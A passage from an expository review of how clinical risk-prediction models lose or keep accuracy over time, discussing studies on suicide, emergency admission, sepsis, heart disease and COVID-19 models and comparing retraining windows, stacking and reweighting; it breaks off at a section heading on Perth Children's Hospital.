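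They suggest two other explanations. The first is that the original AUROC may have been too high, which would make some of the decline only apparent. Deaths are so rare that the original models may have fitted noise. The original test also split the data randomly by visit, so one visit before a death could be in the training set and another before the same death in the test set. The second explanation involves the depression questionnaire, which supplies about a third of the death models' predictors. The share of visits with a recorded answer to its question about suicidal thoughts more than doubled. As with high blood pressure in the Polish intensive care registry, a record once made for selected patients may have become less informative when clinics began making it for many more.

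Calibration was good for most visits but not for those with the highest scores. In the 0.5% of specialist visits with the highest predicted risk, the model predicted that 17.4% would be followed by an attempt, but 12.0% were. That group still had the highest observed rate, ahead of 7.2% in the next 0.5%, so a programme that contacts only the top of the list would still have reached the right people. Walker and colleagues kept the original cut-offs, and in general medical care the one that had marked the top 5% of visits now marked about 7%. A programme staffed to follow up every visit above that score would have had about 40% more visits than it planned for.

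None of the models was in clinical use during the test period, so the result does not include drift caused by clinicians treating patients in response to a model's warnings.

### Fresh scores and old scores in Scotland

Public Health Scotland scores almost the whole Scottish population every month for the risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Family doctors can see the scores and use them to plan care for people with complex needs. The agency ran an earlier version of the model, SPARRAv3, with the same coefficients for about ten years. Liley, Bohner and colleagues developed its successor, SPARRAv4, in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024). SPARRAv4 combines several machine learning models and predicts the risk of either an emergency admission or death within the year. Because the agency planned to leave this model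 unchanged too, they tested how long it would stay accurate.

They trained a version of the model on the records as they stood on 1 May 2014 and froze it. They used it to score the population on five later dates, from 1 May 2015 to 1 May 2017, with each patient's latest data, and compared the scores with admissions and deaths over the following year. Ranking and calibration were essentially the same on all five dates. The data cover millions of people, and the standard errors of the AUROCs in the main analysis were below 0.0005, so a loss large enough to matter would have been visible.

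The team then tested what would happen if a health service never updated its scores, using those calculated on 1 May 2014 to predict admissions in later years. These scores still worked reasonably well after two or three years, but ranking and calibration declined steadily.

The two results are compatible because high risk is often temporary. Someone who has just left hospital after two emergency admissions has a high score but may be well a year later, and the old scores don't account for people who become ill in the meantime. In the Scottish data, people with the highest initial scores had lower scores on average at each later date, while low scores were more stable. Patients' histories changed a great deal over three years, but the relation between a patient's history and the next admission barely changed.

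The loss from using old scores was larger than the gap between SPARRAv3 and SPARRAv4, which was 0.018 in AUROC (0.781 against 0.799). Even with that small gap, the 50,000 people ranked highest by SPARRAv4 included about 4,000 more who went on to have an event than the 50,000 ranked highest by SPARRAv3. A service that refreshes its patient data but never its model can therefore lose much less accuracy than one that updates neither, and the word "static" in a paper may refer to either approach.

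The same data also give a rough idea of how SPARRAv3 had aged. It consists of four logistic regressions, and its coefficients were four to five years old when the researchers compared it with the new models on patients from 2016 and 2017. A new logistic regression, with more predictors and recent training data, reached an AUROC of 0.788, only 0.007 higher than SPARRAv3's. The recent training data can explain only part of that difference, since the new regression also had more detailed information about each patient. Most of the gain from version 3 to version 4 came from more flexible models.

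The Scottish test starts a year after training, so a loss in the first year would not show up in the comparison between dates. For the test of old scores, the researchers used a sample of a million people with complete data at every date, chosen so that the overall admission rate matched the rate in 2014. The result therefore doesn't reflect changes in the outcome rate. The records end in April 2018, so they can't show how the model would have performed in 2020, when people avoided hospitals and patients with a new disease filled the wards. Liley and colleagues call for a check of the pandemic's effects.

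### Inputs that have to keep arriving

A frozen model needs the same predictors in later years. The suicide models use inputs such as "a diagnosis of depression in the past five years", which can still work after the coding system changes if someone works out which new codes belong to that category. The kidney tests in Ji and colleagues' insurance data went wrong because no one had put two codes with the same meaning in the same category.

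Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten kinds of model on the 2022 edition of a national American health survey. The models estimate who has had a heart attack from answers about age, smoking, general health and other illnesses. The researchers then applied the frozen models and their thresholds to 430,755 people who answered in 2023. The models' AUROC changed by no more than 0.002.

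Between the two surveys, however, two questions had become optional for each state. If the researchers had kept only people with complete answers, they would have lost 98.7% of the 2023 respondents. They instead trained the models only on questions that both surveys asked, which lowered AUROC by about 0.002. A health department in 2022 couldn't have done the same, because it didn't yet know which questions would become optional.

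The result is weak evidence that the model stays accurate over time. One year is a short gap, and the outcome is a heart attack at any point in the past. Most people who reported one in 2023 had probably had it before 2022, so the link between their answers and the outcome had little chance to change.

### Same ranking, more alerts

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) covers delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury that develop in hospital. The researchers built a separate model for each condition at each of two German hospitals, a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. They trained the community hospital's models on data from 2009–2017 and tested them on patients from 2018–2021. They trained the heart centre's models on data from 2017–2018 and tested them on patients from 2019–2021.

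None of the six models showed a statistically significant change in AUROC between any two years, but the number of alerts at the community hospital grew.

| Community hospital | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury: AUROC | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Kidney injury: patients affected / patients with an alert | 14.6% / 22.4% | 17.6% / 26.6% |
| Delirium: AUROC | 0.976 | 0.962 |
| Delirium: patients affected / patients with an alert | 2.2% / 10.8% | 2.6% / 15.4% |
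| Sepsis: AUROC | 0.963 | 0.956 |
| Sepsis: patients affected / patients with an alert | 1.7% / 11.9% | 1.7% / 17.2% |

For sepsis, the share of patients with the condition didn't change, but staff would have received 172 alerts per 1,000 stays, up from 119. The rise began before the pandemic. The researchers link it to the growing amount of information in each patient's record, which would raise everyone's score without changing how patients rank. This can't be the whole explanation, because records also grew at the heart centre, where alerts stayed level. One difference is that the community hospital's models were trained on records going back to 2009, but its data contained no medication until 2016, so patients in the later years had a kind of information that most of the training patients lacked.

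The calibration curves moved for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital and slightly for sepsis at the heart centre, but not for kidney injury. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from how they labelled the conditions. They defined kidney injury by laboratory values, and that definition stays the same from year to year. They defined sepsis and delirium by discharge codes, which depend on hospitals' coding practice.

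They also compared net benefit across the years, found no significant difference, and concluded that the models remained as useful as before. The calculation gives little weight to extra alerts. At the sepsis alert threshold, a predicted risk of 2.67%, a false alert counts about one thirty-sixth as much as a correct one. The 53 extra alerts per 1,000 stays therefore lower net benefit by about as much as one and a half missed cases. Nurses who answer the alerts may weigh them differently, and the researchers do mention that too many alerts make staff less responsive.

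The significance tests could also have missed small changes. For kidney injury, the most common of the three conditions, the AUROC at the community hospital rose by 0.009 between 2020 and 2021 (p = 0.24). Based on these numbers, a change of less than about 0.014 could not have reached significance. Sepsis and delirium are far rarer, so even larger changes would not have reached significance.

The task was also easier than most forecasts because the models made their predictions at the end of the stay, from the whole record, so they could partly detect conditions that doctors had already noticed. The study's corresponding author works for Dedalus, the company that develops the models.

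### Nine years of veterans' admissions

*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) describes a longer test in American veterans' hospitals. It compared seven kinds of model, including ordinary logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, on predicting kidney injury acquired in hospital and death within 30 days of admission. In Van Calster and colleagues' summary of the kidney results, the models were trained on admissions from 2003 and tested on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed around 0.75 throughout, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk.

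The share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over this period. If nothing else had changed, a model that was accurate in 2003 would have kept predicting 7.7%, and its observed-to-expected ratio would have dropped to 0.81. But the patients had also become older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, which would normally raise a model's predictions, so the real overestimate was probably larger.

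Random forests and neural networks lost less calibration than most of the regressions. For the models of death, Davis links this to changes in the mix of patients. Flexible models can fit curved relationships that a simple regression treats as straight lines, so they are more likely to stay accurate when the mix changes. A regression with a penalty on large coefficients did about as well as the random forest at predicting deaths. The seven kidney models, by contrast, diverged in calibration when the relationships between predictors and outcome changed, and flexibility alone doesn't protect against that kind of change.

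### Heart disease in England, 2000 to 2010

Among long tests, the clearest decline in how well models rank patients by risk comes from English general practice. In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022) used records of 1.1 million people aged 35 or over to predict who would develop heart failure, stroke or coronary heart disease within five years. They refitted three established risk formulas (QRISK3, Framingham and ASSIGN) to these data, built random forests from the same predictors, and added BEHRT, a deep learning model that processes a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and procedures in chronological order.

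Li and colleagues trained all the models on people who entered the study in 2000 or earlier, then applied them to people who entered in each later year up to 2010. Every model's AUROC fell further the later the patients had entered. The drop was larger for heart failure and stroke than for coronary disease. It was also larger for BEHRT and the random forests than for the statistical formulas, although BEHRT remained the best model in every year. BEHRT had started far ahead, with an AUROC of 0.954 for heart failure in the internal test, compared with 0.895 for QRISK3.

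Machine learning aged better in the veterans' data, but the two studies measured different things. Davis found that flexible models lost less calibration, while all the models kept their ranking ability. Li and colleagues found that flexible models lost more ranking ability, though BEHRT also kept the best calibration in the English data. A model with thousands of inputs can exploit small regularities that help for a while and then disappear, and still rank patients better than a formula with about twenty predictors. When Li and colleagues tested the models in other regions of England instead of later years, BEHRT again lost the most AUROC for heart failure, 0.044 compared with 0.012 for QRISK3.

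Calibration also worsened, most of all for heart failure. The incidence of heart failure changed a lot over the years, while that of stroke and coronary disease did not. The distributions of the predictors barely changed, apart from blood pressure and smoking. Because the AUROC still fell, Li and colleagues infer concept drift.

This argument by elimination has gaps. The researchers labeled patients as free of disease only if they had five full years of records, but counted patients with a diagnosis however soon their records ended. For heart failure, excluding everyone without a known outcome left about 950,000 of three million people. If the number of people who leave the database differs between years, the apparent incidence changes even if the true incidence doesn't. Smoking status was missing for 71% of the cohort, so a shift in that predictor may also reflect better recording. Any of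 these changes can lower a model's accuracy. Because they all happen at once, testing a frozen model on later years measures their total effect but not how much each contributes.

Li and colleagues also refitted the models each year. They trained on people who entered before 2000, allowed five years for the outcomes, and tested on those who entered in 2005–2006. They then moved both periods forward a year at a time until 2010. With refitting, the AUROC varied by less than 2% over the years. Calibration hardly improved, and they conclude that updating can correct for concept drift but not for a change in how common the disease is.

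That conclusion goes too far. Refitting on recent patients does correct for a changed rate, but the refitted models here didn't have recent patients. Because the outcome took five years to observe, their newest training data were five years old when they made their first prediction, and the full training set went back to the 1980s. The refitted models failed because of this label delay, and any method that waits for complete five-year outcomes would fail in the same way.

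### Through the pandemic

Early in 2020, there were few data for predicting which people infected with the coronavirus would become seriously ill, so a research team trained models on influenza patients instead. These SEEK-COVER models predict hospitalization, respiratory failure and death, and their developers made no plan for updating them. In *PandemicPrediction*, Fridgeirsson and Reps applied the models to 4.2 million insured Americans with COVID-19, grouped by quarter from January 2020 to mid-2023.

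The models ranked patients best in the winter of 2020–21. By early 2023 their AUROC had fallen by about 0.07. Over those two years most Americans who wanted a vaccine received one, new treatments arrived and the Omicron variant replaced earlier strains. The share of patients hospitalized also fell at a speed few other diseases match, from 28% in the first quarter of 2020 to 7.5% a year later and 1.8% in the spring of 2022.

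Calibration was poor at the start, with an average error of about 25 percentage points for hospitalization and respiratory failure, because only severely ill people were being diagnosed. In a typical later quarter, the error was 2.5 points for hospitalization, 3.2 for respiratory failure and 0.3 for death. The hospitalization error was smaller than at the start but could still be large relative to the hospitalization rate, since 2.5 points is a third of a 7.5% rate and more than the 1.8% rate of spring 2022.

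Fridgeirsson and Reps conclude that monitoring and occasional recalibration, without wholesale retraining, may be enough for models of this kind. Recalibration would have corrected for the falling rates but would not have restored the 0.07 lost in AUROC. It is unknown whether retraining would have restored it. By 2023, nearly all patients had some immunity, and if their risks had become more alike, they would have been harder for any model to rank. Finding out would require a comparison with a model trained on recent COVID-19 patients, which Fridgeirsson and Reps list as future work.

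Ji and colleagues mention a similar problem at the University of Michigan, where staff had to turn off a sepsis model in April 2020 because it gave so many false alerts. The German hospitals saw no such surge in false alerts, so the pandemic did not affect all hospitals in the same way.

### How often models decline

A single model that lasted or failed says little about the next one. Two studies count across many models instead.

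Ji and colleagues made the most systematic count of declines. They compared the previous year's model with the current year's on 1,010 tasks covering 242 outcomes: 100 new diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 kinds of procedure. If the new model performed better on validation data, they ran a permutation test on held-out patients to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. They counted a decline only if the difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests and the AUROC differed by more than a set margin, by default 0.01.

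Since 62 of the 98 declines occurred in 2020 and there were only 242 outcomes, at least a quarter of the models for 2020 had become outdated. In earlier years, the share was at most 5%. A health service therefore seldom has reason in an ordinary year to replace a model to improve how it ranks patients by risk.

As in the study by Simon and colleagues, the new model is trained on data from the same year it is tested on, so the test overstates what a real annual update would gain. The count also leaves out outcomes with too few patients, which are often the ones a small programme would want a model for.

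*Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) searched the literature up to January 2021 and found 15 clinical studies. Calibration worsened over time in all eleven studies that checked it, and discrimination declined in three of the twelve that checked it. Eight of the 15 studies named a change in the outcome rate as a factor, three named the mix of patients, two named the links between predictors and outcome, and two named a new record-keeping system.

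The pattern agrees with the theory that a model's ranking of patients stays accurate longer than its calibration, but the numbers don't show how common drift is. Guo and colleagues included only studies whose researchers had applied a remedy for drift, and people usually look for a remedy after they have seen a problem. Walker and colleagues tested the suicide models, found little decline and applied no remedy, so their study would not have qualified.

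The 15 studies are also less independent than they look. Davis is the first author of four, and two other researchers are first authors of two each. All three studies that found worse discrimination used data from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and two of them concern the hospital's switch to a new record system. The nine that found no clear loss of discrimination drew on several hospitals. Pooling data may obscure changes at individual hospitals, or the Boston case may be unusual, but 15 studies are too few to tell. The researchers also did not agree on how large a fall counts as deterioration.

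### Which models get tested, and where

Publication can also bias the evidence in the other direction. The people who tested the suicide models, the Scottish score and the German hospital models were largely their developers, who have reason to publish evidence that their models last. A hospital that quietly stops using a bad model rarely writes a paper about it. Nobody knows which of the two biases is stronger.

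Most models are never tested this way. The systematic review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* lists the suicide models from the American health systems among the few that performed well on new patients. It still recommends testing them further on more recent or local data, and it notes that very few suicide models are in clinical use.

The individual tests described here come from the United States, Britain and Germany. Their data share features that help a model stay accurate. The American health systems both insure and treat their members, so their records cover most of a member's care. Scotland has a unique identifier for each patient and national databases of hospital care. Staff were also in place to notice when a code changed.

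Researchers have built models for HIV care in Nigeria and Haiti, but no frozen model from a programme in a low-income country has been tested over a long period, as the Scottish and Californian models have. Data from these programmes may also shift more over time. A clinic may move from paper to electronic records, a donor may stop paying for the outreach workers who recorded why patients missed visits, or a new treatment guideline may change how often patients come in. Each of these changes alters the visit history, which models of dropout depend on most.

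## Experiments on the training years: recent data, old data or both

Researchers can isolate the effect of the training years by testing several models on the same patients and varying only the years of data used to train them. Any difference in performance beyond chance then comes from the training data.

Experiments on the training years can test three claims that researchers often treat as one. Suppose a hospital wants to predict deaths in 2018 and has records from 2008 to 2017.

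| Claim | Models to compare on the 2018 patients |
|---|---|
| Recent data beat old data of equal size | Trained on 2017 / trained on as many patients from an earlier year |
| Recent data added to old data help | Trained on 2008–2017 / trained on 2008–2016 |
| Recent data alone suffice | Trained on 2017 / trained on 2008–2017 |

Adding new data to the old can help even when a model fitted to the new data alone does worse than the frozen model. This happened in the earlier calculation with a small jump in a coefficient.

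### Hospital discharges in Oxford

Results from Oxford's four teaching hospitals allow all three comparisons. In *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2024) estimated each inpatient's probability of leaving within 24 hours. They used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. They tested every model on the same 12 months, from February 2019 to January 2020.

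The researchers first varied the length of the training period from one to 24 months, always ending in January 2019. They then kept the length at 12 months and moved the period back by up to a year. They report the differences as rounded percentages, which imply roughly these AUROCs:

| Training data | Planned admissions | Emergency admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Both years | 0.871 | 0.860 |
| Recent year only | 0.863 | 0.855 |
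| Older year only | 0.855 | 0.846 |

Training on the recent year alone gave an AUROC a little under 0.01 higher than training on the older year alone. Training on both years raised it by about 0.015 over the older year alone and by 0.005 to 0.008 over the recent year alone. All three claims about recent data hold here, if "suffice" allows for a loss of less than 0.01, but the differences are small.

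Training on recent data alone worked only when those data were plentiful. At Oxford, a model trained on just the latest month had an AUROC of about 0.80 for planned admissions and 0.82 for emergencies. Each day a patient spent in hospital counted as a separate example, so one year supplied about 80,000 patient-days for planned admissions and 270,000 for emergencies, and nearly a fifth of these days ended in a discharge. The Chicago HIV clinic, with about 1,500 visits a year, would need decades to collect as much data. Oxford also had almost no label delay, because the hospitals knew each outcome the next day.

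*Dynamic prediction of hospital admission with medical claim data* also favours a short history. Its model uses monthly American insurance claims to update patients' risk of hospitalization, and it trains on only the few most recent time windows. The stated reason is that a short history needs less computer memory and processing.

The Oxford results over a one-year gap may not hold after a larger disruption. When Wei and colleagues applied their frozen model to patients from February 2021 to January 2022, after the first waves of the pandemic, the AUROC for planned admissions was still 0.864. For emergencies it fell from 0.860 to 0.820, and the average error in the predicted number of discharges per day rose from 4.9% to 10.0%. They did not train a model on 2020 data, so the study does not show how much of this loss retraining on recent data would have recovered.

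### Ten single years in Hong Kong

Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026) compared training years over a longer span in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*. They used data from the first 24 hours of 107,653 intensive care admissions at 15 public hospitals in Hong Kong. They trained ten gradient-boosting models, one on each admission year from 2008 to 2017, and tested all ten on admissions from 2018.

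Models trained on data from 2008–2012 generally did worse at predicting death than models trained on later years. The 2008 model had the lowest AUROC, 0.852. The 2013 model had the highest, 0.881, compared with 0.878 for the model trained on 2017, the newest year.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the patients of 2013 happened to resemble those of 2018 most closely. Chance is a simpler explanation. With about 9,800 admissions and 1,700 deaths in a typical year of their data, a single AUROC has a standard error of about 0.005. Testing the models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but the gap of 0.003 between the 2013 and 2017 models is still too small to interpret. The gap of 0.027 between the 2008 and 2017 models is too large to be explained by chance in the test patients alone.

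Age may not explain all of that larger gap. The researchers excluded 24% of admissions because of missing values and do not report equalizing the number of patients per training year. If the early records were less complete, the early models were trained on fewer patients.

The models also predicted how long patients would stay in intensive care. Newer training data helped more consistently with this task. The average error fell from 2.72 days with 2008 data to 2.62 days with 2016 or 2017 data, an improvement of about two and a half hours per patient.

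Zhao and colleagues conclude that retraining on newer data is essential, but their experiment supports only a modest advantage for recent data over much older data. They did not train a model on all ten earlier years and test it on 2018, so the experiment doesn't show whether a hospital should drop its old records. Another result suggests it should keep them. When they pooled all 11 years and tested on random fifths of the data, the AUROC was 0.907, higher than for any single training year, though part of that advantage may come from the random split.

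They also didn't compare the calibration of the ten models, which recent data would probably have improved most. Hong Kong's hospitals use APACHE IV, an intensive-care score published in 2006, which overestimated mortality there from 2008 to 2018. Its AUROC over the whole period was still 0.875, close to that of the best single-year models.

Old data can be much worse for training than recent data when the way of recording changes. *dashi* (2026) introduces a software library for detecting shifts in data and tests it on 2.6 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain from 2014 to 2025. The emergency service changed its protocols and its storage system after 2014, and models trained only on calls from that year had the lowest scores on the other years. A model trained on all the accumulated calls performed steadily on recent ones, so the 2014 calls did no visible harm as a small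 part of the total.

The Valencia test also shows why the test period has to stay fixed. Every model scored unusually well on calls from 2020, whichever years it was trained on, so anyone following a single frozen model through that year would have thought it was improving.

### A recent window or the whole history: EMDOT

A hospital that retrains a model has to decide how far back the training data should go. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, tested this choice on data from six sources with their framework EMDOT (Evaluation on Medical Datasets Over Time).

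Temporal cross-validation tests each model only on the next period. EMDOT extends it by freezing the model trained at each date and testing it on every later period until the data end. This shows how well each model did when it was new, one period old, two periods old and so on.

At every date, Zhou and colleagues trained the model in three ways:

- on a sliding window of the last four periods, which are years in most of the datasets and months in the two on COVID-19;
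- on all history up to that date;
- on a random sample of all history, cut to the same size as the sliding window.

The random sample distinguishes two reasons a long history might help. If training on all history beats the window but the sample does not, the benefit comes from having more patients. If the sample also beats the window, the older patients provide information the recent ones lack.

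The table gives the results for logistic regression, except for the X-rays, where it gives those for a neural network. Three of the datasets come from SEER, the American cancer registry.

| Data | Event predicted | Period | Records | Recent window compared with all history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (SEER) | Survival for 5 years | 1975–2013 | 462,023 | Similar when new, worse at 8–22 years old |
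| Lung cancer (SEER) | Survival for 5 years | 1975–2013 | 457,695 | Similar when new, worse at 8–22 years old |
| Colon cancer (SEER) | Survival for 5 years | 1975–2013 | 254,112 | Little difference |
| COVID-19 inpatients, United States | Death | 2020–2022 | 941,140 | Better at every age |
| COVID-19, southwestern Pennsylvania | Death within 90 days | 2020–2022 | 35,293 | Worse |
| Intensive care (MIMIC-IV) | Death in intensive care | 2009–2020 | 53,050 | Similar or slightly better when new, worse later |
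| Liver transplant waiting list | Death within 180 days | 2005–2017 | 143,709 | Similar or slightly better when new, worse later |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 14 findings | 2010–2018 | 376,204 | Similar or slightly better when new, worse later |

The two COVID-19 datasets cover almost the same months, but the recent window beat all history in the national data and did worse in the Pennsylvania data. An average four-month window contains about 28,000 deaths in the national data, which come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and about 250 in the Pennsylvania data. With 28,000 deaths and few predictors, a logistic regression gains almost nothing from more patients. The random sample of the national history did about as well as the whole of it, and the recent window beat both, so the advantage came from recency. In Pennsylvania, the random sample and the recent window both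 did worse than all history, so the model needed more patients, however old their records.

The same was true of the intensive-care patients, the transplant candidates and the X-rays. Once a model was at least one period old, training on all past data worked better than training on only the recent window. Training on a random sample of the same size, drawn from all years, worked about as well as training on the recent window.

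EMDOT counts a model as new when it is tested on held-out patients from the last period of its own training data. A hospital's next patients always come from a later period, so even if it retrains every year, its model is at least one period old when used. At that age, training on a recent window had already lost its slight advantage.

The dates in the intensive-care and X-ray data are approximate. To protect privacy, the database gives only a three-year range for each patient, and Zhou and colleagues used the middle year. Patients are therefore clustered in certain years, and a "four-year" window may contain one or two of these clusters. This could blur real changes, so the stability of these two datasets is weaker evidence than that of the transplant data.

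### Why old records protected the cancer models

For breast and lung cancer, even models trained on a random sample of all the historical data outperformed those trained on the recent window once the models were 8 to 22 years old. The old records therefore helped for some reason other than their number, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the benefit to changes in what the registry recorded.

SEER records how far a tumour has spread in "extent of disease" fields. It used one version of these fields from 1983 to 1987 and a more detailed one from 1988 to 2003, then replaced that too. The fields predict survival well, so the AUROC of new lung cancer models jumped when each of the two versions was introduced. A model trained on four years of the 1990s had data only from the 1988 version and relied on it, so its AUROC dropped when those fields disappeared after 2003. Models also trained on patients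 from before 1988 avoided the drop, probably because they had learned to predict without the fields.

Retraining could not have fixed the models quickly. They predict five-year survival, so outcomes for patients diagnosed in 2004, the first without the 1988 version, would not have been complete until 2009. Until then, only old data had complete examples of patients without those fields.

The simulation leaves out the delay before outcomes are known. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, a model for 1995 learns from patients diagnosed up to 1995, although nobody knew the five-year survival of the latest patients until 2000. A real model would have been at least five years old on EMDOT's scale when it was first used. This matters for the choice of training window, because models trained on the recent window matched those trained on all history only while they were new on that scale.

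Old records are useful here because some fields that were missing from the earlier data were missing again later. But old records would contain no information about the effect of a new treatment that no earlier patient had received.

Zhou and colleagues also compared types of model, all trained on the whole history. For colon and lung cancer, gradient boosting and a neural network beat logistic regression for the first four years after training, then fell behind it. On the national COVID-19 data, they fell behind after seven months. But gradient boosting remained the best model throughout for breast cancer and the transplant list. In the English study of heart disease, the flexible models lost more ranking ability than the simple formulas. A hospital that plans to leave its model unchanged for years might therefore choose a different type from a hospital that retrains often.

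Zhou and colleagues conclude that training on a recent window can be better when conditions change fast, the model is simple, the predictors are few and the data are plentiful. Of the eight datasets, only the national COVID-19 data fit that description. They evaluated the models with the AUROC and a related measure of ranking, so the result doesn't show which window gives the best-calibrated probabilities. A model trained on all history may be less well calibrated if the event rate has changed.

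### Combining an old model with a new one

A hospital that retrains on all its data treats old and new records alike. In *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022) kept the old and new data separate and used a third model to set the weight of each.

They predicted acute kidney injury in patients admitted to the University of Kansas Medical Center between 2010 and 2017. The old data were the 30,368 admissions of 2010 and 2011. Each year from 2012 to 2017 served in turn as the new data, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. For each year, the method has five steps:

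1. Fit a gradient-boosting model to the old data.
2. Continue training that model on the new year's patients, which gives an adapted old model.
3. Fit a separate model to the new year's patients alone, using the settings chosen on the old data.
4. Use both models to predict the risk of every patient in the new training set.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from these two risks.

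The last two steps are called *stacking*, and the regression has the form

log-odds of kidney injury = c + u × (risk from adapted old model) + v × (risk from new model)

The weight u is large if the old model still predicts well, and shrinks towards zero if practice has changed so much that the old model adds nothing to the new one. The constant c is estimated from new patients, so it also adjusts the general level of predicted risk. This was useful in Kansas, where the share of admissions with kidney injury fell from 16.9% in 2010 to 12.8% in 2017, but the researchers reported only the AUROC, which this adjustment doesn't affect.

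In every year and at every sample size, the stacked model had a higher AUROC than both the unchanged old model and the model trained on the new year alone. When the researchers used all the new training data, its AUROC for kidney injury of any severity was between 0.783 and 0.828. They reported an average gain of 0.02 over the old model and 0.04 over the new one. This conflicts with their statement that the new model beat the old one in all six years, because the stacked model should then have gained more over the old model than over the new one. They may have swapped the two numbers, but either way the average gain over each model was a few hundredths.

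The results support the claim that adding recent data to old data helps, and they count against the claim that one year of recent data is enough. With only a quarter of the new training data, about 3,300 to 4,100 admissions, the new model did worse than the old one from 2012 to 2014 but better from 2015 to 2017. The new sample hardly grew over those years and stayed smaller than the old one, but by 2015 the old data were four years out of date. With all the new data, the new model's lead over the old one grew steadily but never exceeded 0.051.

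The number of events also mattered. A quarter of the 2012 training data contained about 34 patients with the most severe kidney injury, compared with about 236 in the old training data, and from 2012 to 2014 the new model predicted this outcome clearly worse than the old one. For moderate or severe injury combined, the new model trained on a quarter of the data predicted better than the old one in every year but 2012, although it had fewer than a hundred cases to learn from. Results for the most severe injury are especially uncertain because each year's test set contained only about 35 to 50 such patients.

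As in the tests by Simon and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues, the new training data come from the same year as the test patients. This exaggerates how well both the new model and the stacked model would predict the following year. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare the stacked model with a single model trained on all the old and new patients, which is simpler, or with the adapted old model from step 2 alone, which may already provide much of the gain. Without these comparisons, the study does not show whether stacking is worth the extra work.

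### Reweighting records from before a coding switch

Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, used insurance claims to study how the American switch to ICD-10 diagnosis codes in October 2015 affected models that predict heart failure and stroke in patients with coronary artery disease. They translated all the old codes into new ones with the official conversion tables and kept only the first three characters. Even so, a model trained on patients up to the end of 2013 lost accuracy slowly until the switch and then sharply between October and December 2015. The suicide models, which group codes into broad categories, did not lose accuracy in predicting attempts after the same switch.

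After such a break, an analyst has many old records and few new ones. Lee and colleagues kept the old records but weighted each patient to make the old data resemble the new. Suppose each patient has one code, and code X makes up 80% of the old data and code Y 20%, while in the new data the shares are 60% and 40%. Giving patients with X a weight of 0.75 and patients with Y a weight of 2 gives the old data the new shares (80 × 0.75 = 60 and 20 × 2 = 40).

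The real data have about 1,500 codes and many per patient, so a computer searches for weights that minimize the difference in code shares. The weights can't be negative and must add up to roughly the number of patients. Code shares ignore the order of diagnoses, so the researchers also trained a neural network to compress each patient's sequence of visits into a short list of numbers. The weights must reduce the difference in the averages of those numbers too. When the prediction model is trained, an error on a patient with weight 2 counts twice as much as one on a patient with weight 1.

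Lee and colleagues state that this method beat a model trained only on new data by about 17.2% in AUROC. Their results, for predictions 360, 180 and 90 days ahead, allow a check:

| Event and days ahead | New data only | Reweighted old data | Difference | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, 360 | 0.582 | 0.660 | 0.078 | 13.3% |
| Heart failure, 180 | 0.580 | 0.703 | 0.123 | 21.3% |
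| Heart failure, 90 | 0.618 | 0.728 | 0.110 | 17.8% |
| Stroke, 360 | 0.533 | 0.609 | 0.076 | 14.3% |
| Stroke, 180 | 0.536 | 0.632 | 0.096 | 17.9% |
| Stroke, 90 | 0.566 | 0.672 | 0.106 | 18.6% |

The 17.2% is the average of the six relative gains. In absolute terms, the AUROC rose by 0.10 on average, from 0.57 to 0.67. The starting AUROC was very low partly because the new data covered only three months. In the main experiments, that period supplied 1,380 to 3,024 patients, and the old data about ten to eighteen times as many. A neural network trained on so few patients with so many possible codes did little better than chance. Matching also lowered the scores, because the researchers paired each patient who developed the disease with one of the same age and sex who did not, which removes two of the strongest predictors.

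The comparison also changes both the number of patients and the weighting. Another of their experiments isolates the effect of weighting by training models on the old data with and without weights and testing both on patients from January 2016 onwards. Weighting raised the AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve, a summary of precision over all cut-offs) by 0.002 to 0.02 across six types of neural network. The test patients and the measure differ from those in the table, but these gains are small enough compared with the 17% to suggest that most of it came from the old records themselves rather than from reweighting them.

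It is also unclear how much the new records were used in training. Lee and colleagues label the better model as trained on both old and new data, but their formula for the final training step adds up errors over old patients only. If the formula describes what they did, the new records affected only the weights. The experiment would then compare a large amount of adjusted old data with a small amount of new data, and would not show how much a model gains from training on both.

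The small benefit of the weights fits the theory of covariate shift. The weights depend on patients' codes and not on their outcomes, so they can correct a change in how common each code is but not a change in what it means. If doctors applied a code to milder cases after the switch, the old patients with that code would still reflect the higher risk of more severe cases, however they were weighted. The model can learn the new risk only from new patients with known outcomes.

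## Simulated deployments: frozen models against regular retraining

After choosing which years to train on, a hospital must decide how often to retrain. Researchers test this with a form of temporal cross-validation, replaying old records in date order as if the model had been in use at the time. They score each period's patients with the current model and refit it only on scheduled dates. They also score the same patients with a frozen model, which is never refit. All schedules are therefore compared on the same patients, and no model is trained on patients from the period it is tested on.

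### Nine schedules at Perth Children's Hospital

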